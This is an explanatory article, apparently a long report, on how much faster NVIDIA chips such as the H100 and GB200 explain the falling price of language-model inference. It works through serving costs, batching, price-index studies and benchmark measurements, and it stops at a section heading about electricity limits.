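# Do better chips such as the H100 explain the falling cost of AI inference?

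## What it costs to serve a language model

Inference means running a trained language model to produce answers. Since 2021, the price of an answer of a given quality has fallen at least several-fold each year. Over the same period, NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, has released several generations of faster hardware. How much of the fall in price do the better chips explain?

Besides better chips, three other factors could explain the falling cost of inference. Engineers have improved the software that runs models on chips. Developers have learned to build models that reach the same quality with less computation. Providers, the companies that run models and sell access to them, may have cut their profit margins to compete. All of these can be true at once, so the question is how much each contributes. Answering it requires understanding how an hour of chip time becomes text that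 a customer pays for.

### Tokens and the two phases of inference

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Providers charge for the tokens in both the customer's prompt and the answer, and quote prices per million tokens. The model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, set during training. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 30 gigabytes (GB) if the provider stores each parameter in 8 bits (one byte), and 60 GB if it uses 16 bits.

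The chip first processes the prompt ("prefill") and then writes the answer ("decode"). It can process all the prompt's tokens at once because the whole prompt is available from the start, but it has to write the answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), arithmetic speed often limits prefill, and memory speed limits decode.

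The difference comes from how much work the chip does each time it reads the model's weights. The weights sit in memory beside the processor, and the memory bandwidth limits how fast the processor can read them. When the model processes a thousand-token prompt, one reading of the weights serves all thousand tokens. When it writes, each reading produces only a single token for a single user. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the arithmetic units stand idle while they wait for the weights.

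The chip also has to move intermediate results from each conversation. It stores these for every token to avoid computing them again, and reads them back each time it writes a new token. The stored results are called the key-value cache, or "conversation memory" here. All users can share one copy of the weights, but each needs a separate conversation memory.

Memory does not always limit writing. *SPAD* (2025), a study of specialized inference chips, finds that writing moves toward the arithmetic limit when many requests share a chip. Memory speed starts to matter when the model reads prompts that are very short (64 tokens, say) or very long.

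Providers also charge more for written tokens than for prompt tokens. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a benchmark report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of the cloud company Crusoe, which charged $1.35 per million prompt tokens and $5.40 per million written tokens for the open model DeepSeek R1.

How much each phase matters depends on what people use models for. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) finds that they spend a larger fraction of their time in the memory-limited phase. Coding agents send very long prompts. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro in which the median request had about 88,000 tokens of prompt and 413 of answer. Most of a prompt like this repeats earlier turns in the session, so the system can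 reuse the stored conversation memory and skip most of the computation.

### What makes up the price

The price of a task breaks down as follows:

> price per task = tokens used × (hourly chip cost ÷ tokens produced per hour) × markup

The part in brackets is the cost of serving one token. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* computes it the same way, dividing a chip's hourly price by 3,600 and by the tokens the chip produces per second, then multiplying by a million to get the cost per million tokens. For a provider that rents its chips, the hourly cost is the rent. For an owner, it is the purchase price spread over the chip's working life, plus power and housing. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* puts the hourly cost at $2.21 for NVIDIA's recent GB200 chip and $2.65 for its successor, the GB300. The markup is a multiple of cost,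 so 1 means the provider sells at cost and 2 means it charges double.

Prompt tokens and written tokens have different costs, so a provider has to calculate the cost of each separately and add the results. The provider also has to average the tokens produced per hour over every hour it pays for, since a chip that sits idle at night costs nearly as much as a busy one.

Better chips lower the price per token if they produce more tokens for each dollar of hourly cost. A chip with twice the throughput (tokens per second per chip, summed over all users) at twice the rent leaves the price unchanged. Serving software increases the number of tokens per hour from a chip the provider already has. Better models can reduce cost in two ways. A smaller model, or a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token, raises throughput. A model can also reach the answer in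 fewer tokens, although the spread of reasoning models has pushed the number of tokens used upward.

Competition among providers affects their markup. Competition further up the supply chain affects the hourly chip cost, where its effect can be mistaken for technical progress. The price of an NVIDIA chip includes NVIDIA's own margin. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, so a provider who bought one in 2025 got the same computing power for less money.

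Three of the four explanations therefore affect the same term, the number of tokens produced per hour. In *InferenceMAX™*, Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) attribute yearly jumps in performance to hardware and continuous gains on top of them to software. Hardware and software also depend on each other and on the model. A new chip's fast 4-bit arithmetic helps little until someone writes software that uses it and the model can answer well with its numbers cut to 4 bits. Where the gains are separate, they multiply, so a chip that doubles throughput and software that triples it together cut the cost to a sixth. It makes more sense, then, to state each contribution as a factor than as a share of a total.

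### A worked example

A model with 30 billion parameters in 8-bit form has 30 GB of weights, which fit on a single H100. NVIDIA lists that chip with 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The chip has to read all 30 GB once to write each token, which takes about 9 milliseconds, so a single user gets about 112 tokens per second, or about 402,000 per hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the rate that *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) also uses, the cost is about $5 per million tokens.

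Now suppose 64 users send requests at the same time. The chip can read the weights once and use them to compute the next token for all 64 users, which is called batching. Each user still gets 112 tokens per second, but the chip produces 64 times as many in total, so the cost drops to about $0.08 per million tokens with the same chip and model.

The calculation assumes that the chip reaches its full listed bandwidth, that prompts take no time to process and that 64 requests are always waiting. It also ignores computing limits and conversation memory, but their effects are easy to estimate.

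Computing limits turn out to be harmless at this batch size. Each parameter requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Erdil derives the batch size at which this arithmetic takes exactly as long as reading the weights:

> b = (p × C) ÷ (2 × B)

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, C the chip's operations per second and B its bandwidth in bytes per second. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. (NVIDIA's page lists twice that, a figure that relies on skipping zeros among the weights.) The formula gives a batch of about 295 users. In this simplified picture, adding users slows no one down until the batch reaches that size. Beyond it, a larger batch slows everyone down, and the cost stays at its minimum of about $0.017 per million tokens.

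Conversation memory makes a larger difference. The weights leave 50 GB of the H100's memory free, or about 0.8 GB for each of the 64 users. If long conversations fill that space, the chip must read 80 GB instead of 30 GB for every round of tokens. Each user's speed drops to about 42 tokens per second, and the cost rises to about $0.21 per million tokens. A bigger batch does not solve this problem, because every additional user adds more conversation memory to read. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that this part of the work is limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

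| Case (30 GB model, one H100 at $2 an hour) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user | 112 | 112 | $5.00 |
| 64 users, conversation memory ignored | 112 | 7,150 | $0.08 |
| 64 users, conversation memory fills the chip | 42 | 2,680 | $0.21 |
| 295 users, conversation memory ignored | 112 | 33,000 | $0.017 |

A provider can also lower the single-user cost in quite different ways. If it stores the weights in 4 bits, the chip reads 15 GB per token and the cost halves to about $2.50. If it instead rents an H200, a later chip with 1.4 times the bandwidth, at the same price, the cost falls to about $3.50. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token would lower the cost to about $0.50. That saving shrinks in a batch because different users' tokens use different parts of the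 model.

### Why the cost on a given chip is a curve

Once conversation memory is taken into account, batching more users on a chip raises throughput but lowers the speed each user receives, which engineers call interactivity. Patel and colleagues compare this to choosing between a city bus, which is slow but spreads its cost over many passengers, and a race car.

A provider can also pay for more speed by splitting the model across several chips. Each chip then reads only part of the weights, so the tokens come sooner. But the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer, which takes time no matter how fast the memory is. Erdil approximates the delay per exchange among N chips as 2 microseconds × (√N − 1), with four exchanges per layer. For Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters in 80 layers, the formulas give a top speed of roughly 240 tokens per second on about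 26 H100s at 16-bit precision. Adding more chips beyond that number makes the answer slower. At the top speed, each token uses about 2.6 times as much chip time as in the cheapest arrangement.

These simplified formulas leave out limits on network bandwidth and assume there are always enough requests to fill the batch. Speed can cost much more in the market. When Anthropic introduced a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6, customers got about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary trade-off between speed and throughput, not to new hardware.

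The cost of serving a token can vary widely even on a single type of system. In November 2026 the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published results for NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, under different loads. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two of them. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, about 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804, about 161 for each user. If both runs used the same amount of hardware, a token in the second run cost about 61 times as much as one in the first. In the busier run, one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token, compared with about a fifth of a second in the lighter run.

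The cost per token on an H100 therefore varies with the speed at which it serves each user, so a single figure means little unless that speed is given. A common reference point is 35 tokens per second for each user. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* treats this as the minimum users expect, and Patel and colleagues found that a mid-range provider of DeepSeek R1 ran at about the same speed. The relationship between cost and speed also differs from chip to chip, so one chip's advantage over another depends on the speed at which they are compared.

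Quilici and colleagues report that the leading AI laboratories judge systems by performance per dollar at each level of interactivity, the wait for the first token, and the time to finish a whole task. Arithmetic speed, which specification sheets usually feature most prominently, is a poor guide to any of these on its own. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore also compares chips on memory and on communication between chips.

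### NVIDIA's chips since 2020

The A100, released in 2020, was NVIDIA's current data-center chip when the price decline began. The H100 followed in 2022, with nearly twice the memory bandwidth. The A100 could already do 8-bit arithmetic on integers, and the H100 added an 8-bit floating-point format, which covers a much wider range of values. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the arithmetic a chip can do in a second, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

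The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100 but has more and faster memory, with 141 GB at 4.8 terabytes per second (NVIDIA, 2024). This improves performance on tasks limited by memory, but comparing the chips' arithmetic speeds would not show it.

The next generation, Blackwell, began with the B200 in 2024 and added a 4-bit floating-point format. NVIDIA sells the B200, like the H100, in servers of eight linked chips, and the GB200, a version of the same chip, in racks of 72. The size of the linked group (the "scale-up domain") matters for large models, which need many chips at once, because the links inside it carry roughly seven to ten times as much data as the network outside. Epoch AI's sales estimates include the GB200 from the last quarter of 2024 and the GB300 from the second quarter of 2025. The GB300 has 1.5 times the memory of the GB200 and, on paper, 1.5 times the 4-bit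 arithmetic speed, but the same memory bandwidth.

Vera Rubin is NVIDIA's newest platform. The company announced during 2026 that the platform was in full production, and in November NVIDIA (2026) presented Vera Rubin's first results on the MLCommons test.

Chips come into wide use later than these dates. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and H200 together took the largest share of spending on AI chips in every quarter of 2023 and 2024, and that Blackwell overtook them only in 2025. Older chips stay in service after that, so at any given time providers serve customers with a mix of generations.

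## How fast prices have fallen, by each way of counting

Published estimates of how inference prices are changing range from a fall of 900× a year to a rise of 18× a year. They differ mostly because they hold different things constant. An estimate can track the price of one model, the price of a fixed level of quality, the cost of a finished task, or the cost of using the best model on the market.

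A price that falls 10× a year is a tenth of its original level after one year and a hundredth after two.

### The cheapest model that reaches a given score

The best-known estimates track the fixed-performance price, the lowest price of any available model that reaches a set score on a benchmark (a standard test). *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller 2024), from the venture capital firm a16z, tracks the cheapest model in each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public in November 2021, it was the only model that could do this, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later the cheapest was Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, at $0.06. That is a thousandfold fall, or 10× a year. No model scored 83 until GPT-4 in March 2023. By November 2024 the lowest price for that score had fallen about 62-fold, or roughly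 12× a year.

The search covered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's Llama family, so it may have missed cheaper ones. Appenzeller also warns that developers can train a model on the test questions, by accident or on purpose. Such a model looks better than it is, which makes the price of real quality appear to fall faster on the graph than it does.

Epoch AI did a broader version in 2025 with six benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, mathematics, coding and chat. Each time a model set a new record on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. Epoch AI then listed every later model that reached the threshold at a new low price, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50.

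The extremes are less surprising given the data behind them. The slowest trend is for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a coding test and covers 18 months. The fastest is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and is based on only four models, released within seven months in 2024. Over those months the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens, a factor of about 60. Extending the fitted line to a full year gives about 900×, but no price was observed to fall that much in a year. Most of the drop came with the release of Microsoft's small model Phi 4, which cost about an eighteenth as much as the cheapest earlier model to reach that score.

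The fastest trends in the data all start after January 2024. When Epoch AI excluded earlier data, the median price decline rose from 50× to 200× a year, but it was unsure whether such rates would last.

Both studies use prices per token, which works only if the models use about the same number of tokens to answer a question. Reasoning models use far more than others, so Epoch AI left them out. Token use still made some difference among the remaining models. For the score that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached on GPQA Diamond, the price per token fell 400× a year, but the cost of running the test fell 200× a year.

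### Counting the tokens as well

A group at MIT avoided this problem by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged for them at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025 and include reasoning models. For GPQA Diamond they have 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted this equation:

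> log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

The equation transforms the score to stretch differences near 0% and 100%, where further gains are hard. The coefficient c is the rate at which cost changes for models with the same score. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer who cares about those two things would ignore the rest.

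The cost fell 5.3× a year for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 11.7× a year for a set of competition mathematics problems. The paper's headline figure is a fall of 5× to 10× a year. The 90% confidence ranges are wide, at 2.4× to 11.5× for science and 5.3× to 25.9× for mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, the central estimate is 4.7× a year, but with only 13 data points the result is compatible with no fall. If the sample includes every model instead of only the models that offered the best value, the rates drop to 3.8× for science, 7.0× for mathematics and 1.6× for software.

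Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates of decline are so far below those Epoch AI published in 2025. They count the extra tokens that newer models use. They start in 2024, so they miss the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also have almost ten times as many models per benchmark, so a single cheap release affects the result less.

A later Epoch AI report gives a similar figure. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize its results in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The report tracks the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess over the past three years. That cost fell 47% per quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original cost after a year, a 13× fall. Costs fell 7× to 10× a year on the games and 16× to 19× on the mathematics. Roodman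 and Bye add that coarser evidence shows a similar pace back to 2021.

The average covers a wide range of rates, because the decline slows sharply as each level of performance ages. Just after a model first reaches a score, the cost of that score falls 66% per quarter, or 75× a year. Two years later it falls 32% per quarter, or 4.7× a year. In the MIT data, the rate similarly varies with difficulty. The cost of the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31× a year, while the cost of the lowest band fell only 1.7×. A study of mostly recent achievements will therefore report a much faster decline than a study of older ones, even if both use the same prices.

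The most striking example in the Epoch AI report belongs to the fast early phase. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored as well for about $0.0004. Roodman and Bye put the drop at 725-fold, which is more than 80× a year. (They call the earlier model o3, but the release date they give is that of its smaller relative, o3-mini.)

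### A price index for the whole market

Fixed-performance prices show the lowest price for a given level of performance at each moment. Economists who measure inflation want an average over everything on sale instead. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built indices of this kind for January 2025 to July 2026, using 21,024 list prices from 86 providers linked to 4,605 benchmark scores.

One index follows each model's own price from month to month. It fell by 0.07 a year in natural logarithms, which means prices were divided by e^0.07, or about 1.07, each year, a fall of about 7%. A model's price hardly changes once it is on sale, even though its provider could run it on newer chips. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a company changing the price of a proprietary model.

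The other index adjusts for quality, using a method that economists have long applied to computer prices. Zhu combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability score for each model, then uses a regression to estimate how much price rises with capability and how the price of a given capability changes from month to month. This index fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7× (0.51 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval of 1.1× to 2.4× a year.

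The quality-adjusted change has two parts:

> change in index = change in average price − value of the change in average capability
>
> −0.51 = 0.07 − 0.58

The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. The index fell because the models became better at roughly the same price. Nearly all of the movement came in months when new models entered the market, and February and September 2025 account for half of the total. DeepSeek R1 contributed the most in February and GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, in September. The index did not fall over the first seven months of 2026.

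The gap between 1.7× and 13× a year is partly due to sellers charging surprisingly little extra for capability. In the main version of the index, a model one standard deviation more capable costs only about 1.75 times as much, so a large gain in capability counts as a modest fall in price. Averaging also contributes, but it can't explain the whole gap. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and its price per token fell by only 1.6× a year for a level set at the middle of the range in January 2025, and by 2.3× for a higher one. The Epoch AI report searches across models, reasoning settings and limits on token use, so unlike these per-token prices, its figure also captures savings from models that need fewer tokens. The two studies also use different periods and thresholds.

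Other studies of prices per token find similarly moderate rates. Zhu reports that an OECD price index fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or about 2.4× a year, although the index also covers models for media other than text. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly 2.9× a year if spread over six years. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, which are declines of about 1.9× and 1.6× a year.

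Giving popular models more weight can also change the average a great deal. For 56 models on the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, a quality-adjusted index fell about 7× when every model counted equally and about 22× when Zhu weighted models by the number of tokens customers used. The sample is small and covers only one marketplace, but it suggests customers moved toward the models where value improved fastest. The main index doesn't weight models by usage, so it may understate what the typical token buyer gained.

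#### What happens without the suspect benchmarks

Zhu tested whether contamination (models having seen test questions during training) could distort the index. Ten benchmarks link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. The test could check nine of them, and six behaved differently for models released in different years. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

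Removing those six benchmarks barely changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the distances between them and lowers the estimated price of an extra unit of capability. The main index then declines by 1.4× a year instead of 1.7×. Zhu also tried two other ways of handling the uncertainty in the capability scores. These give declines of 2.1× and 2.4× a year with all ten benchmarks, and 1.4× and 1.5× without the six. The difference made by removing the six is statistically clear for these two methods but not for the main index.

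Across all these versions, the quality-adjusted price falls 1.4× to 2.4× a year. An earlier version of the paper reported 2.1×, and 1.1× for unchanged models, because it included August 2026. The August prices came from live web pages, while all earlier prices came from archived ones. The drop in August mostly reflected this change of source, since the typical model listed in both July and August kept the same price.

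The same weakness affects every estimate based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that using knowledge about benchmarks in training seemed to have become more common since 2024, which is also when the fastest price declines it measured began.

### What businesses paid

Spending records reflect discounts and which models customers choose, while list prices do not. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles spending for US businesses. The average price its customers paid per million tokens fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. By then, OpenAI's customers were paying $0.48 and Anthropic's were paying $0.90.

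Ramp's chief economist attributes the decline to a mix of price cuts and customers switching to cheaper models. OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since its launch, so the price of an existing model can drop sharply, though such drops were rare in the data behind the indices. The most advanced models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. A company that switches to a weaker model lowers its average price even if no seller changes its prices. These figures therefore measure what firms spend per token, and the quality of those tokens varies over time.

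In April 2026, according to Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?*, businesses paid an average of $0.62 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with a list price of $3.00. Ramp attributes the gap to caching, because providers charge much less for parts of a prompt that they have already processed and stored. If customers learned to use caching more over time, actual prices fell faster than list prices. The report's average across all models was $0.72, too far below the other series' March figure of $1.15 for the two to be joined into one trend.

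Ramp also found that token use among its customers rose 1,001% (11-fold) between January 2025 and April 2026, while spending rose 497% (6-fold). If both figures cover the same businesses, the average price per token fell by a factor of about 1.8 over those 15 months, or a factor of about 1.6 per year. It fell even though customers were moving to more expensive models for much of this time. Premium models' share of costs rose from 5.7% in June 2025 to 55.9% in April 2026.

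### Why the best model costs more to use

The price of the top models has changed little since the market began. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2021. Appenzeller notes that in late 2024 OpenAI charged $60 per million written tokens for o1, its leading model. *RealityBench* (2026), a test of how well models document physical work, lists OpenAI's best model in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, at $50 per million written tokens and the small GPT-6 Luna at $0.50. Sellers charge about the old top price for their most capable new models, and cheaper models later catch up in capability.

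But the number of tokens per answer has changed. Reasoning models become more accurate on many tasks as they use more tokens, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a 2025 talk by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI. The price per task can therefore rise while the price per token falls. For example, an answer from an older model that uses 500 tokens at $10 per million would cost $0.005. An answer from a reasoning model that uses 10,000 tokens at $2 per million would cost $0.02, four times as much, even though the price per token is a fifth of what it was. Whether the buyer is better off depends on how much better the answer is.

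The table lists the main estimates by what each one prices and what it holds constant.

| What the study prices | What it holds constant | Study and period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token | The model | Zhu, 2025–2026 | Falls 1.07× |
| A token, average of the market | Capability | Zhu, 2025–2026 | Falls 1.7× (1.4× to 2.4× across versions) |
| A token, cheapest model | Benchmark score | Epoch AI, 2021–2025 | Falls 50× (9× to 900×) |
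| A whole benchmark, best-value models | Benchmark score | Gundlach and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Falls 5× to 10× |
| A benchmark question, cheapest model | Benchmark score | Roodman and Bye, about 2023–2026 | Falls 13× |
| A completed task, average of the market | Capability | Zhu, 2025–2026 | Unclear |
| A whole benchmark, best model available | Nothing | Gundlach and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Rises 3× to 18× |

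The entry for completed tasks is unclear because there is little data. Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests, then adjusted for capability as before. The resulting price per task rose under some methods and fell under others, and the margin of error always included no change. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the Epoch AI report. Zhu withdrew a finding on the price per task that was in the first version of the paper. The result covers too few of the models responsible for the fall of 13× a year to contradict it.

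The last row of the table tracks the cost of running whichever model holds the record at the time. On the three benchmarks in the MIT study, that cost rose between 3× and 18× a year, though the exact rates are uncertain because each benchmark had only five to seven record holders. The cost can rise even while tokens get cheaper. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score requires 100 times as many, the record costs 10 times as much as before. Gundlach and colleagues mention an extreme case from 2024, when OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles.

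Buyers therefore have to pay for some of the progress in benchmark scores. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that scores on GPQA Diamond would have improved about half as fast if the cost of running the test had stayed the same. The difference was much smaller on the mathematics and software tests, possibly because developers improved those skills through extra training, which does not directly raise the cost of an answer.

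## The case that better chips explain the decline

The speedups NVIDIA claims for its chips are large enough to account for most of the fall in prices. In 2022 NVIDIA announced that the H100 would run large language models up to 30 times as fast as the A100. NVIDIA (2024) then promised that a GB200 rack would be up to 30 times as fast as the same number of H100s, for as little as 1/25 of the cost and energy. If both maximum speedups applied to all workloads, a chip from 2024 would do 900 times as much work as one from 2020. That is about 5.5× a year, within the range of 5× to 10× that Gundlach and colleagues found for the yearly fall in prices.

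Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis initially doubted the second promise. After testing the hardware, they concluded that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had "under promised".

### How a new generation makes tokens cheaper

Faster memory directly lowers the cost of writing tokens. The A100's memory delivers about 2.0 terabytes per second, the H100's 3.35 and the B200's about 8. Reading the 30 GB model from the earlier example once takes 15 milliseconds on an A100, 9 on an H100 and just under 4 on a B200.

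Newer chips also cost more per hour, so the saving is smaller than the speedup. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* lists the hourly cost of each chip in July 2026 for a very large cloud company that owned it. The B300 is nearly the same chip as the GB300, but NVIDIA sells it in servers of eight.

| | H100 | H200 | B200 | GB200 | B300 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
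| Cost per chip per hour | $1.17 | $1.22 | $1.73 | $1.86 | $2.26 | $2.31 |
| Chips joined by the fastest links | 8 | 8 | 8 | 72 | 8 | 72 |

The B200 has 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth and costs 1.5 times as much per hour, so its faster memory alone would cut the cost of a token by a factor of about 1.6.

The amount of memory can matter as much as its speed. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* compares the H100 with the H200 on an open model with 70 billion parameters. At about 53 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.222 on the H100 and $0.112 on the H200, although the H200 has only 1.4 times the memory bandwidth. Both setups handled about 64 requests at once, so the H100 setup must have used about twice as many chips. The likely reason is that the model's weights take up 70 GB in 8-bit form, which leaves 10 GB for conversation memory on an H100 and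 71 GB on an H200.

#### Fewer bits per number

The H100, unlike the A100, can work directly with 8-bit floating-point numbers. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) measured the effect of switching from 16 bits to 8 on both chips. On the H100, the switch raised maximum throughput by 31% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token). Two mixture-of-experts models gained 69% and 74%.

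The A100 has to emulate the 8-bit format in software. Switching to that format made Llama 17% more expensive to serve on the A100, because the emulation took more time than the reduced memory traffic saved. One of the mixture-of-experts models still became 27% cheaper to serve.

Blackwell chips go further by using 4-bit numbers. Their widely quoted speed of 18 to 20 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second assumes that the chip skips zeros among the weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the rate without skipping at about half that, which is still about five times the H100's 8-bit rate. Using fewer bits can make answers worse. Patel and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 scored very slightly lower with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, but they used an easy test of school mathematics that could hide larger differences.

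#### From 8 linked chips to 72

The third improvement helps very large mixture-of-experts models most. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Most of the parameters belong to "experts", blocks of weights that the model can use or skip. In each expert layer, the model picks eight of 256 experts for each token.

If a provider runs a full copy of the model on each eight-chip server, every chip holds 32 experts per layer. If it spreads one copy over 64 chips, every chip holds only four. Patel and colleagues explain how this raises throughput:

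- Each chip has more memory left for conversations, so it can serve a larger batch.
- Each expert receives tokens from eight times as many users, so one reading of its weights does eight times as much work.
- The system reads fewer duplicate weights. Five separate copies have to read about 3.35 trillion parameters per round, while a single shared copy reads 670 billion.

Spreading the experts across chips adds communication, because at every expert layer each chip has to send its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts and then collect the results. A 72-chip rack can do this over its fast links, but when the experts are spread across several eight-chip servers, the chips have to wait for the slower network between servers.

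Comparing the B300 with the GB300 comes close to isolating the effect of the links, since the chips are very similar and cost almost the same per hour. SemiAnalysis finds that when DeepSeek R1 serves each user 95 tokens per second, generating a million tokens costs $0.080 on the B300 and $0.052 on the GB300, a 1.5× gap. The gap grows to 2.7× at 167 tokens per second but disappears at 240, because serving each user that fast requires batches too small to fill even the slower network.

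### What NVIDIA promised and what testers measured

NVIDIA's 2022 figure of 30× was a projection for Megatron, a model with 530 billion parameters. The technical blogger kipply could account for only 9× to 11× when reconstructing it. Faster arithmetic contributed about 3×, 8-bit numbers 2×, and using 32 chips instead of 16 another 1.7×. A footnote in NVIDIA's announcement points to a further cause. Under a one-second time limit, the H100 cluster processed 60 requests at once and the A100 cluster only 4. The limit left the A100s almost unable to batch requests, which made their tokens very expensive.

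For its 2024 promise, NVIDIA also compared the worst case for the older H200, using 8-bit numbers, with a reasonable case for the GB200, using 4-bit numbers, as SemiAnalysis pointed out at the time.

In February 2026 Patel and colleagues published measurements of chips running DeepSeek R1. The H100s had a strong setup that spread the model's experts over several servers and used separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers. At 116 tokens per second for each user, the GB200 rack still produced up to 98 times as many tokens per chip as the H100s, and the GB300 rack up to 100 times as many. The racks used 4-bit numbers while the H100s used 8-bit ones, and when both used 8-bit numbers, the largest gap was 65-fold.

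The racks cost more per hour, so their advantage per dollar is smaller. Patel and colleagues put it at 9.7× when each user gets 40 tokens per second and 65× when each gets 116. The H100 and the first Blackwell chips came out about two years apart, so these gains correspond to roughly 3× and 8× a year. At the higher speed, better chips alone could match the whole yearly fall in the price of answers of a given quality.

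Patel and colleagues found that at 35 tokens per second, about what a mid-range provider offers, the eight-chip B200 system gave the most tokens per dollar, ahead of the rack. It did so with the help of speculative decoding, which guesses several tokens ahead and lets the model check them all in one pass.

### A comparison worked through

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* compares the two systems using 8-bit numbers, prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. At 54 tokens per second for each user, a million tokens cost $0.59 on the H100 and $0.082 on the GB200.

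Dividing the hourly cost of a chip by the cost of a million tokens gives the number of tokens it produces in an hour, in millions:

> H100: $1.17 ÷ $0.59 = 1.98 million tokens per hour, or about 550 per second
>
> GB200: $1.86 ÷ $0.082 = 22.7 million tokens per hour, or about 6,300 per second

These totals include prompt tokens, which make up about eight ninths of the traffic. The GB200 handles 11.4 times as many tokens per second and costs 1.6 times as much per hour, so each token costs about one seventh as much. The same calculation at higher speeds gives the other rows of the table.

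| Tokens per second, each user | H100, tokens per second per chip | GB200, tokens per second per chip | H100, cost per million | GB200, cost per million | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 550 | 6,300 | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7× |
| 77 | 220 | 5,700 | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16× |
| 100 | 150 | 4,700 | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20× |

The gap widens mainly because the H100's throughput falls by almost three quarters between the first row and the last, while the GB200's falls by a quarter. To reach 100 tokens per second for each user, the H100 system has to cut its batch from about 95 requests to 16. The GB200 system cuts its batch from about 1,550 to 333, so each reading of the weights still serves many users.

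DeepSeek R1 is especially hard to serve on H100s because it does not fit in a single eight-GPU server. Its weights take up 671 GB in 8-bit form, and the eight H100s have 640 GB of memory between them. The provider has to split the model across servers and send data between them over a slower network. A GB200 rack has enough memory for many copies of the model, and fast links connect all of its GPUs.

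The result also depends on the hourly costs, which are estimates. If the GB200 cost $2.21 an hour instead of $1.86, and the H100's cost stayed the same, the gap at 54 tokens per second would be 6× instead of 7×.

### When electricity is the limit

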